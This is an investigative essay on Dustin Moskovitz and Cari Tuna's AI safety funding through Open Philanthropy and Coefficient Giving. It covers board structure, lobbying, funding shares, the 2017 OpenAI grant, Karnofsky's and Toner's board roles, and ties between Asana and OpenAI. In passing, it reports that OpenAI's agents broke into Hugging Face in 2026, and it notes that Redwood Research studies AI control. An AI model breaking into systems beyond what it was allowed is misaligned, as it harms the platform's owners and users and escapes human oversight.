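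Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for much of her time in philanthropy she had not fully felt the urgency of AI safety, and had relied on colleagues who were closer to it. If that is right, the AI programme grew because she deferred to her staff. She is still involved, though. Forbes India reported that she doesn't usually talk to grantees but takes a weekly walk with Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, to discuss matters such as strategy and how fast to spend.

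The couple have more formal power through the boards than these habits suggest. Grantmakers work for Coefficient Giving LLC, whose four board members are Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell. Researchers work for a separate nonprofit, Coefficient Giving Research, whose board has Rakesh Mehta in place of Hassenfeld, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The two main donors hold half the seats on each board, and Tuna chairs both. As of 2025, they also covered the organisation's running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*.

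They could therefore shut down a programme without rejecting a single grant. None of this shows that they have used that power to change what an AI safety group says. But the power means that Coefficient Giving is not independent of Good Ventures, even though its staff choose the grantees.

Hassenfeld's seat raises a similar problem outside AI. He co-founded GiveWell and helps to govern Coefficient Giving, which in 2026 made the $1 billion commitment described in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell says the two organisations have separate governing bodies, and that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together pay at most 20% of GiveWell's own operating costs. Most of the commitment is for other charities, so Hassenfeld needn't gain personally, but he still has an ordinary conflict of interest.

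### The political arm

American law limits how much charities and private foundations can lobby. The couple have a separate organisation for that work, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, formerly the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without those limits. It must publish a tax return but need not disclose its donors to the public.

Siviq's *Cari Tuna*, which collects entries from tax filings, lists Tuna as the Action Fund's president and director in 2018. In one early use of this route, Open Philanthropy recommended a $2 million grant to a criminal justice group for work that included lobbying and ballot campaigns, and a 501(c)(4) paid it.

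The fund also hires its own lobbyists. According to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, it first did so in 2021, when it paid one firm $110,000 to seek more government spending on pandemic prevention. Legis1, which covers lobbying disclosures, found two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 for work by the Kyle House Group. Neither report details a subject, so the lobbyists may have been working on AI, pandemics or foreign aid, all of which Coefficient Giving supports.

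Even if all of it was for AI, $220,000 in a quarter is tiny beside the $63 million Public First says it spent on the midterms. But the lobbying reports don't cover the Action Fund's grants to other groups, and a grant can pay for lobbying too.

### The totals, and what goes to AI

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organisation has given away $7 billion so far and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. In its chief executive's 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving reported directing over $1 billion that year, an increase of more than 50%, which puts the 2024 total at roughly $650 million. The next table shows total giving alongside the part for AI. The yearly AI figures are Coefficient Giving's own and cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding. The figures for technical research alone come from the 2025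 letter, and the first row comes from an outside analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*.

| Period | All causes | AI | Technical safety research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 | about $2.8 billion | about $336 million | no figure |
| 2024 | roughly $650 million | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026, expected | $2 billion | over $1 billion | no figure |

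AI's share of the money rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about a third in 2025. The long-run share of 12% is hard to reconcile with the later rows, since it would mean that half of the AI grant money over eight years was given in 2024. The outside analysis may have left out security and fieldbuilding, or stopped before the end of 2024.

The 2026 figures don't match either. Coefficient Giving has set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI, and had already put over $150 million into biosecurity by September. These alone exceed the $2 billion figure. The difference may be because a commitment can cover several years of payments, or the $2 billion figure may be too low. Either way, AI will probably account for a little under half of the year's commitments.

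This growth surprised even Berger, who wrote in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because his staff might spend their time starting new organisations that could use more money later. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The largest AI grants it has announced this year are for research:

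- **Resolution** received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. It is a new organisation, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power.
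- **Redwood Research** is to get more than $70 million over two years. It studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users.
- **Epoch AI**, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years.

These grants total nearly $300 million. None of them is primarily for AI safety advocacy, so treating the whole $1 billion as a lobbying budget badly overstates how much goes to advocacy. Research can still affect politics. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. Smith asked Berger whether safety infrastructure like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said it clearly would not.

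Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a total for advocacy. Subtracting technical research from its AI figure for 2025 leaves $194 million, but much of that went to security and training. It's unclear whether the figure includes policy grants, because the organisation doesn't name policy among the kinds of work the figure covers. But it does fund policy work. Tuna says it supports think tanks and journalism, among other things, and it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

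### The other donors

Jaan Tallinn has funded AI safety for about as long as Moskovitz and Tuna have. He has reported that his donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024, most of them aimed at reducing existential risk.

The Future of Life Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped in 2015, no longer needs that help, because Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. The institute spends the money on its own advocacy and on grants to others. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so one of the best-known pieces of AI safety advocacy came from a group that got almost none of its wealth from the Facebook fortune.

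Anthropic and its staff are newer donors. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, and its founders have pledged far more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in charitable assets, according to TNW. Most of that is still in shares, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on disease research as well as on protecting society from AI's risks.

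Governments also fund AI safety work. Britain put an initial £100 million (about $125 million) into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Government and company money sometimes goes into the same projects. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for a research fund that the institute had created, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, and this spending is the hardest to count. Berger wrote that people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big companies. A team of 100 people at $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving's technical research grants in 2025.

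### What share of the field this is

No one has a complete list of AI safety spending, so any percentage depends heavily on what the total leaves out. The next table divides the sums above by several different totals. Its first row uses Weiss-Blatt's count for Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

| What the count includes | From Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Whole count | Share |
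|---|---|---|---|
| Four large donors, all years | about $336 million | over $1 billion | about a third |
| Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, 2024 | $168 million | $219 million | 77% |
| The same, plus Britain's first £100 million | $168 million | about $344 million | 49% |
| Technical research in 2025, plus an imagined company team of 100 | $157 million | $357 million | 44% |
| Coefficient Giving and the whole OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | over $1 billion | over $2 billion | about half |
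| Money raised by Public First Action | at most $40 million | $80 million | at most half |

The 77% figure is too high because it omits every other private donor except Tallinn. But the omitted donors would have had to give more than $117 million that year to bring Open Philanthropy's share below half. The Future of Life Institute and smaller donors might have given part of that. It therefore seems likely that Open Philanthropy provided more than half of the private grants for AI safety in 2024.

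Adding governments and companies lowers the share to well below half. The 49% is too low for the funders it counts, because the British money in the table covers more than one year, but the table also leaves out every other government and nearly all company spending. The 2026 row understates the share, because much of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to medicine.

Another problem with the all-years row is that it depends on when we count Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute. The gift was worth about twice as much as all the AI grants that the outside analysis attributed to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy looks like the smaller funder for the whole period if we count the gift when he gave it, but like the dominant funder in most years if we count it only as the institute spends it.

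The evidence is thinnest for advocacy, which is the subject of the accusation. Anthropic supplied half of Public First Action's money, so Moskovitz and Tuna supplied at most the other half and possibly none. They are more important as funders of research groups and fellowships that inform policy, such as CSET, RAND and Horizon. Nobody has published a total that combines funding for these groups with election spending, so any precise figure for the couple's share of AI safety advocacy would be a guess.

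Companies and governments pay their own safety researchers, but the couple's money helped train some of them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Coefficient Giving says MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

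We also can't infer much about any one group from a funder's share of the whole field. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so Resolution depends on it entirely, whichever row of the table is right. A university department that gets a small grant for one project depends on Coefficient Giving far less.

### Are they "Big Tech billionaires"?

The label is accurate about where the wealth came from. Moskovitz kept his stake in Facebook after he left, so he kept getting richer as the company grew.

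Calling Dustin Moskovitz a "Big Tech billionaire" is misleading about what he controls now. Owning 6% of Facebook in 2011 did not let him run it, because Zuckerberg held most of the votes, as he does at Meta today. Moskovitz has real power at Asana, but hardly anyone counts it as Big Tech. Someone who hears that a Big Tech billionaire is paying for AI safety advocacy would probably picture the head of a company like Meta or Google, with products to protect.

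*Forbes India* names Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google co-founder Larry Page, among Coefficient Giving's other billionaire donors in 2025. Google is a frontier AI developer, so on paper this is a stronger link to the AI industry than Moskovitz's old job at Facebook. But *Forbes India* ties these donors' money to funds for reducing lead poisoning and promoting economic growth, not to AI.

The label may fit better in a few years. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives, and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the wealth AI companies create. Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." If Anthropic's staff supply much of the money, critics will be able to point to donors who work for a frontier developer, which they can't do with Moskovitz and Tuna.

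## The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017

Moskovitz and Tuna do not work for a frontier AI developer, but they helped fund one through Open Philanthropy, which announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017. OpenAI was then a little-known research nonprofit. Because OpenAI received the money, it had no payments to withhold if Open Philanthropy displeased it. Critics therefore need a less direct explanation of how the grant could have led Open Philanthropy, or the advocates it funds, to be lenient toward OpenAI. For instance, the grant might have given Open Philanthropy shares in the company or tied the funder's reputation to OpenAI's.

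### The terms and the reasons

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI did not have to spend on any particular project. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this broader proposal. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI itself, so a donor who wanted only more safety research would have had good reason to restrict the grant to that. Open Philanthropy wrote that general support would probably do some good on its own, but the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Good Ventures gave the same reason in its notice of the grant.

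Open Philanthropy thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, the organisations building it would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore wanted to partner with an organisation outside academia and government that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted best. Vicarious, another AI company, might have qualified too, but it published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

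Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a leading laboratory's interest in safety would make the subject more respectable, so that good researchers could build careers in it.

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It explained that it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect, and that OpenAI had other substantial funding, so the grant would not make up too high a proportion of the total. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's total giving for AI safety at more than $580 million, of which the OpenAI grant is about 5%.

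The two organisations had not always agreed about the risks of AI. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasised distributing AI as broadly as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for example if a breakthrough was easy to misuse and its inventors should have kept it secret. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to this view, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it no longer knew of any clear disagreements. It expected new ones because their leaders had started from different assumptions, which it thought would make their discussions more productive. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's write-up before publication, which may have softened it.

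OpenAI later became more secretive. Musk testified in 2026 that the "open" in its name had stood for open source, meaning that anyone could use and change its software. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) notes that the company has largely moved away from that model. Open Philanthropy had argued for being ready to keep some things secret, but OpenAI would probably have made this change with or without Karnofsky on its board, because a company that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to keep them to itself.

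### Why the grant gave no ownership

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors decide how it spends its money, but it has no shares to sell and cannot pay out its surplus as dividends. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so Open Philanthropy couldn't have bought shares in it.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, with a cap on their profits. *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, a summary of the evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Microsoft got a claim on future profits, but the earlier donations, including Open Philanthropy's grant, did not become investments. The last year of the grant overlapped with the new structure, and Karnofsky was on the nonprofit's board when OpenAI adopted it, so he may have had some say in the change.

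Musk's experience shows how little a donor can claim. He gave OpenAI about $38 million, somewhat more than Open Philanthropy did, but evidently received no stock for it. In late 2022 he complained to Altman about Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment, and Altman offered him a chance to buy stock. Musk testified that the offer "felt like a bribe", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*.

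At the trial, Musk's lawyer argued that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by turning itself into a business (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Even this theory would not have made Musk an owner, because he wanted up to $134 billion returned to the nonprofit rather than to himself. The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

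By then OpenAI had restructured again. In October 2025 the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a social purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the restructuring. The Foundation's donors own no part of that stake.

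The grant therefore gave Moskovitz, Tuna and Good Ventures no financial interest in OpenAI's success. They could have bought shares separately after 2019, and documents from 2017 cannot show whether they did, but the grant is not evidence that they own part of OpenAI.

Daniela Amodei went on to work at OpenAI, and Karnofsky has stated that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her. This interest can hardly explain the 2017 grant, because OpenAI had no shares to give its employees before it created the for-profit arm. It did give him a conflict of interest in his later years at Open Philanthropy.

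### The shared house

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties when it announced the grant. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that she also lived in the house during the engagement.

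The advisers' jobs are probably a bigger problem than where they lived. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI because it considered it one of the two leading organisations of the right kind, and it wrote that this judgement rested largely on its technical advisers' views. At least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, and even honest researchers tend to think well of the laboratory they have chosen to join. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and its judgement turned out to be correct. Still, a reader in 2017 had reason to want an opinion from someone with no personal ties to OpenAI.

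The household also makes the grant's effect harder to judge. Amodei and Christiano already worried about the risks of AI, and they could talk to Karnofsky at home. If OpenAI took safety more seriously after 2017, the reason may have been people like them, who were at OpenAI before the grant.

We know about these ties because Open Philanthropy published them. In August 2017, five months after announcing the grant, it stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that its thinking had changed about what information was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few disclosures that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant.

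Open Philanthropy left the OpenAI disclosure up, which suggests the timing of the change was less suspicious than it may look, since an embarrassed funder would have wanted to remove that disclosure most. The concern for privacy is also reasonable, because few people would want their employer to publish whom they live with. But the change made outside scrutiny harder. The 2015 write-up of the Future of Life Institute grant showed readers which staff members were friends or housemates of the people involved. For most later grants, readers have to trust Open Philanthropy to deal with such ties internally.

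Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relationships that could bias them, including relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The organisation's lawyers then recommend a remedy. They may ask the investigator to tell the people who approve the grant about the relationship, or they may take the investigator off the grant. This should work reasonably well when one employee has a friend at a grantee, but less well if most of the staff like the same organisation, because the replacement reviewer would like it too.

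Coefficient Giving now generally discourages the kind of arrangement that was the main reason for the OpenAI grant, in which its staff serve on a grantee's board. A director's duty of loyalty, the legal obligation to put the organisation's interests first, can clash with a job at a funder. The policy allows staff to serve on boards under certain conditions, but suggests that they consider attending as observers or just giving detailed feedback.

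### What Karnofsky did on the board

When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it said it would later assess whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading research groups, and how far the two organisations still agreed about the main risks. It planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years, when it would consider renewing it, but it did not promise to publish the reviews.

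OpenAI remained a leading group, but it is much harder to tell whether Karnofsky changed what it did. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He added that OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than a company in its place would otherwise have been.

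A defender of the grant, who had reread correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about it, gave a similar account. The defender said Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but admitted that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. Neither account identifies a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky.

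Karnofsky may also have missed things. In 2022, the year after he left the board, someone asked him about OpenAI's use of non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticising the company. He replied that he hadn't signed one and didn't know whether OpenAI used them. This doesn't show whether OpenAI used them during his four years on the board, but a director whose job was to oversee governance might have been expected to ask.

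The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020. Mathews and Goldman report that the departing group was partly worried that the company was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research. Open Philanthropy had hoped for a better result after three years of partnership. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch Anthropic.

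### Helen Toner and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI (2021) announced in September 2021 that Helen Toner was joining its board. Toner was director of strategy at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy supports, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Altman and Brockman praised her in the announcement.

OpenAI did not present Toner as Open Philanthropy's representative, and Karnofsky has said that the grant secured a seat for only "a few years", though some observers have guessed that he recommended her as his replacement. Her links to Open Philanthropy were that she had worked there and that her employer received its grants. Those links could have made her want to please Open Philanthropy, but they gave it no right to tell her how to vote.

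In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner voted to remove him, as did Adam D'Angelo, who also sat on Asana's board. Employees objected, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

Toner voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive when OpenAI was the most celebrated AI company in the world. Her vote counts against the idea that the ties that began with the grant made people close to Open Philanthropy loyal to OpenAI's management and led them to protect the company. It is weaker evidence about grantees who had no vote. Toner may also have believed that removing Altman was best for OpenAI, whose directors owed their loyalty to a nonprofit with a mission rather than to him.

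The vote cannot show that the funder's circle was beholden to OpenAI. Trouble at OpenAI might have helped Anthropic, where Karnofsky's wife was president, but favouring Anthropic is a separate accusation that needs its own evidence.

Testimony in the Musk case suggests that the directors may have had a simpler motive. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dismissal, said under oath that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She did not believe him, according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Her account doesn't prove that this incident led to the vote, but it means that a senior manager also had reasons to distrust Altman, so Open Philanthropy isn't needed to explain the board's distrust.

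Unsealed evidence from the case also shows that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, held about $4 billion in OpenAI shares when Altman was out. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, so his stake did not decide his vote. He later supported Altman's return, as did most of the employees, many of whom also had money in the for-profit business. Their stakes may have influenced them, but they may also have liked Altman or feared that the company would collapse.

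In an article for Harvard's law and technology journal, Fan and Nguyen connect the crisis to OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI had put a nonprofit in charge of a for-profit company, citing safety concerns, and the combination led to friction on the board. By their account, some conflict was likely no matter who sat on the board.

### Christiano's return

Christiano, Karnofsky's other housemate in 2017, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated AI models for the American government. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. He also attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. As a government adviser, he is to recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

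The committee has direct power over safety decisions, according to 80,000 Hours, so Christiano may now have more influence over safety at OpenAI than Karnofsky ever did. His qualifications explain the appointment well enough. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, and the Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Critics could still link the appointment to the 2017 grant, though the Foundation's announcement mentions no donation.

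### Did Open Philanthropy pay with its approval?

Some early critics thought Open Philanthropy had gained its board seat mainly by lending OpenAI its reputation. Defenders of the grant had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman (2017) drew the opposite conclusion in the blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

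One reader of the post objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need Open Philanthropy's endorsement. She had also never heard anyone call OpenAI serious about safety because of the grant. Hoffman answered that he was less worried about people who already knew the field than about newcomers a year later, who would see OpenAI on a list of AI safety grants and assume that the experts approved of it.

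Another reader noted that OpenAI's $1 billion was only a pledge, and that $30 million might be a large part of the cash it had. Hoffman replied that this would make the grant worse, because it would have substantially enlarged an organisation he believed was increasing the risk. He thought Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI either money that made a real difference or mainly its approval.

Evidence from the Musk trial supports the reader's point about cash. Musk pledged $1 billion and gave about $38 million, according to *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, although OpenAI's lawyer said he had promised to help raise that sum. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was almost four-fifths of what Musk gave. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total expenses were roughly $32 million. A payment of $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that.

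So the grant was not a token payment, and Hoffman's reason for thinking OpenAI must have wanted an endorsement was mistaken. OpenAI may have got an endorsement anyway. People in the effective altruism movement took jobs there, and even supporters of the grant have worried that it encouraged them. One supporter guessed that these employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He didn't think most of them had joined because of the grant, and he gave no detailed calculation. But if he is even roughly right, the grant could have had a bigger effect by persuading a few talented people to join than through the money itself.

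### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

The more serious charge is that Open Philanthropy helped a dangerous company move faster. Karnofsky accepts that, other things being equal, faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare for it. OpenAI worked mainly on making AI more capable, and the grant was unrestricted. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that general support would probably be beneficial on its own, so it can't say it tolerated OpenAI's research only to get the board seat.

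Defenders usually reply that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway. The defender who reread the correspondence was effectively certain that OpenAI would have got going without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. The original donors might also have given more.

One critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. Thirty extra draws would give about a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough, so a laboratory with $30 million more might have an impressive result to show investors when it next raised money. This argument holds only if nobody else would have supplied the $30 million and investors would have refused to pay without a breakthrough. The defender disputed the second condition because he had seen a pure research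 laboratory raise money on an appealing story and smaller achievements.

The trial produced some evidence about both assumptions. Other donors were less reliable than their pledges suggested. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings* reports that Musk's decision to stop funding OpenAI contributed to the founders' falling-out. So he, at least, might not have replaced a missing $30 million.

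But the founders were already looking for funding beyond donations. In 2017 they discussed a for-profit conversion, a merger with Tesla and a cryptocurrency offering, according to *A Billion-Dollar Myth*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that they also considered giving Musk a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary and the right to appoint four directors. Since they were considering terms like these, they would probably have found $30 million elsewhere without Open Philanthropy's grant.

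If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to business. Investors expect a return, which gives a company reason to release products quickly, so OpenAI might have moved faster without the grant. It might also have moved more slowly, if it had spent a year failing to agree terms with anyone. The trial evidence doesn't show which was more likely, but it makes it harder to accept the simple charge that $30 million more for OpenAI meant faster AI.

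The grant was probably not the main reason OpenAI grew so fast. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, more than 400 times as much as Open Philanthropy gave. Early money can do more than later money, though, because it keeps an organisation alive until the later money comes.

Open Philanthropy's best defence would be that Karnofsky's influence made up for any amount its money sped up OpenAI's work. Critics answer that the influence did not last. By early 2024, none of the directors safety advocates had considered allies remained on the board, and some critics think giving up Open Philanthropy's board seat in 2021 was a worse mistake than paying for it. One defender objected that Altman's return was not certain when the board dismissed him, and that people would judge the grant differently if he had stayed away. That is a fair warning against hindsight, but the grant was meant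 to change OpenAI's behaviour, and its defenders have yet to name a decision it changed.

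## The links between Asana and OpenAI

Altman bought shares in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, a year before OpenAI received the 2017 grant, so a suspicious reader might also explain the grant as a favour to a business associate. Asana and OpenAI have since shared a director, Adam D'Angelo, and they now buy each other's products.

### Altman's investment

Asana announced on 30 March 2016 that it had raised $50 million from investors led by Altman. He was president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and had helped to found OpenAI less than four months earlier. Asana's *Raising $50M* (2016) lists the other investors, who included D'Angelo, Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, and several venture capital firms. Most of them used Asana's software. Moskovitz and his co-founder, Justin Rosenstein, also invested their own money.

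*Former Facebook Execs Raise $50 Million More for Latest Venture* (Clancy, 2016) reported that the deal valued Asana at $600 million. If that figure includes the $50 million raised, the investors together bought about 8% of the company, and Altman bought only part of that. Asana's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists everyone the company knows to own more than 5% of either class of its shares. Altman is not on the list, so his stake now is small or nil.

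The investment gave Altman a reason to want Asana to do well. It gave Moskovitz no share of OpenAI, and Forbes India reported in late 2025 that neither he, Tuna nor their foundation owned any of the company. The only documented payments in the other direction are the 2017 grant and some small fees Asana has paid OpenAI for AI services. Both went to OpenAI, not to Altman.

The grant would have been an expensive reward for Altman's investment, since $30 million is more than half of what all the investors put in together. Moskovitz was also a billionaire who was investing in the same round, so he hardly depended on Altman's money. Altman had an ordinary reason to invest, too. He said most people at start-ups lack a good sense of what their company needs to get done, and he thought Asana's software would help.

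Altman's investment in Asana shows that he and Moskovitz had done business together before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz may have trusted OpenAI more because he knew one of its founders, and no public document rules that out. But if taking someone's investment creates loyalty, Moskovitz should also feel some towards Zuckerberg, who invested in Asana too and whose company now competes with OpenAI.

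### D'Angelo's two board seats

D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer until 2008 and joined Asana's board that December. He was on OpenAI's board by November 2023, when he voted to dismiss Altman, and was still there in April 2026. He therefore sat on both boards for more than two years.

D'Angelo left Asana's board at its annual meeting on 8 June 2026. Two other directors resigned with him, and the board shrank from ten members to seven. Asana's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the departures as an orderly refreshment of the board and denies any disagreement. Companies tend to describe departures this way, but there is no sign that he left because of OpenAI.

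D'Angelo's seats on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI gave him a conflict of interest. In March 2026 he had about 1.2 million Asana shares, worth roughly $11 million at the price in early December. An OpenAI director with that much money in Asana might want OpenAI to sell the company AI services cheaply. But that conflict concerns the price of software, and D'Angelo has no vote on grants from Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving because he is not on either board.

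Asana's board has other connections to the AI industry. Andrew Lindsay, a director since 2021, works on cloud and AI deals at Microsoft, an OpenAI investor. Marc Boroditsky, who joined in 2025, is chief revenue officer of Nebius, an AI infrastructure company. Software companies often recruit directors from businesses like these, so a shared director is weak evidence that two companies work together on anything else.

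### What the companies sell each other

Asana must tell its shareholders about any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a large shareholder has a material interest. The next table shows its deals with the two AI companies for the year to 31 January 2026.

| Company | Asana paid for AI services | Asana received for its software | Why Asana disclosed the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
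| OpenAI | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | D'Angelo was on OpenAI's board |
| Anthropic | $1.1 million | $0.6 million | Moskovitz owns a minority stake |

The last column supports what Forbes India reported. If Moskovitz had a material interest in OpenAI, Asana should have named it here, as it did with Anthropic.

Asana's revenue that year was $790.8 million. Payments from OpenAI made up about 0.04% of it, so losing OpenAI as a customer would barely affect Asana. Asana paid the two AI companies $1.4 million in total, less than the $1.7 million it paid HubSpot, another software company, in office rent. It may also buy AI models through cloud providers, which would make its spending on them higher, but even several times as much would be a minor expense.

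The trade can't explain the 2017 grant either, because OpenAI was still a research nonprofit then. It could only influence later grants, and it gives Moskovitz very little reason to favour OpenAI in those.

### What Moskovitz owns

Moskovitz has much more at stake in Asana's own success. In March 2026 he owned about 129.8 million shares, or 54% of the company. MarketBeat's *Asana (NYSE:ASAN) Announces Q4 2027 Earnings Guidance* gives a share price of $9.70 on 1 December, so his holding would be worth about $1.26 billion if he hasn't bought or sold any shares since March. Good Ventures owns 1.7 million of those shares, worth about $17 million, very little for a foundation with billions of dollars.

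He also has 74.2% of the votes, because most of his voting power comes from shares with ten votes each. He would have more without a restriction he accepted in 2022, when he bought 19.3 million new shares from Asana. The company votes those shares, and any he has bought since, in the same proportions as the other holders of ordinary shares vote theirs. By March 2026 the restriction covered 38 million of his shares.

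Moskovitz kept buying Asana shares as the company grew, whereas founders usually sell. He owned about 36% of Asana when it went public in 2020 and more than 51% by June 2023, according to News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*, a French version of a CNBC interview. He presented the purchases as the best way to invest for his philanthropy, not as a way to gain control. The investment has done badly so far. His holding was worth about $2.6 billion in June 2023 and is worth roughly half that now, although he has more shares.

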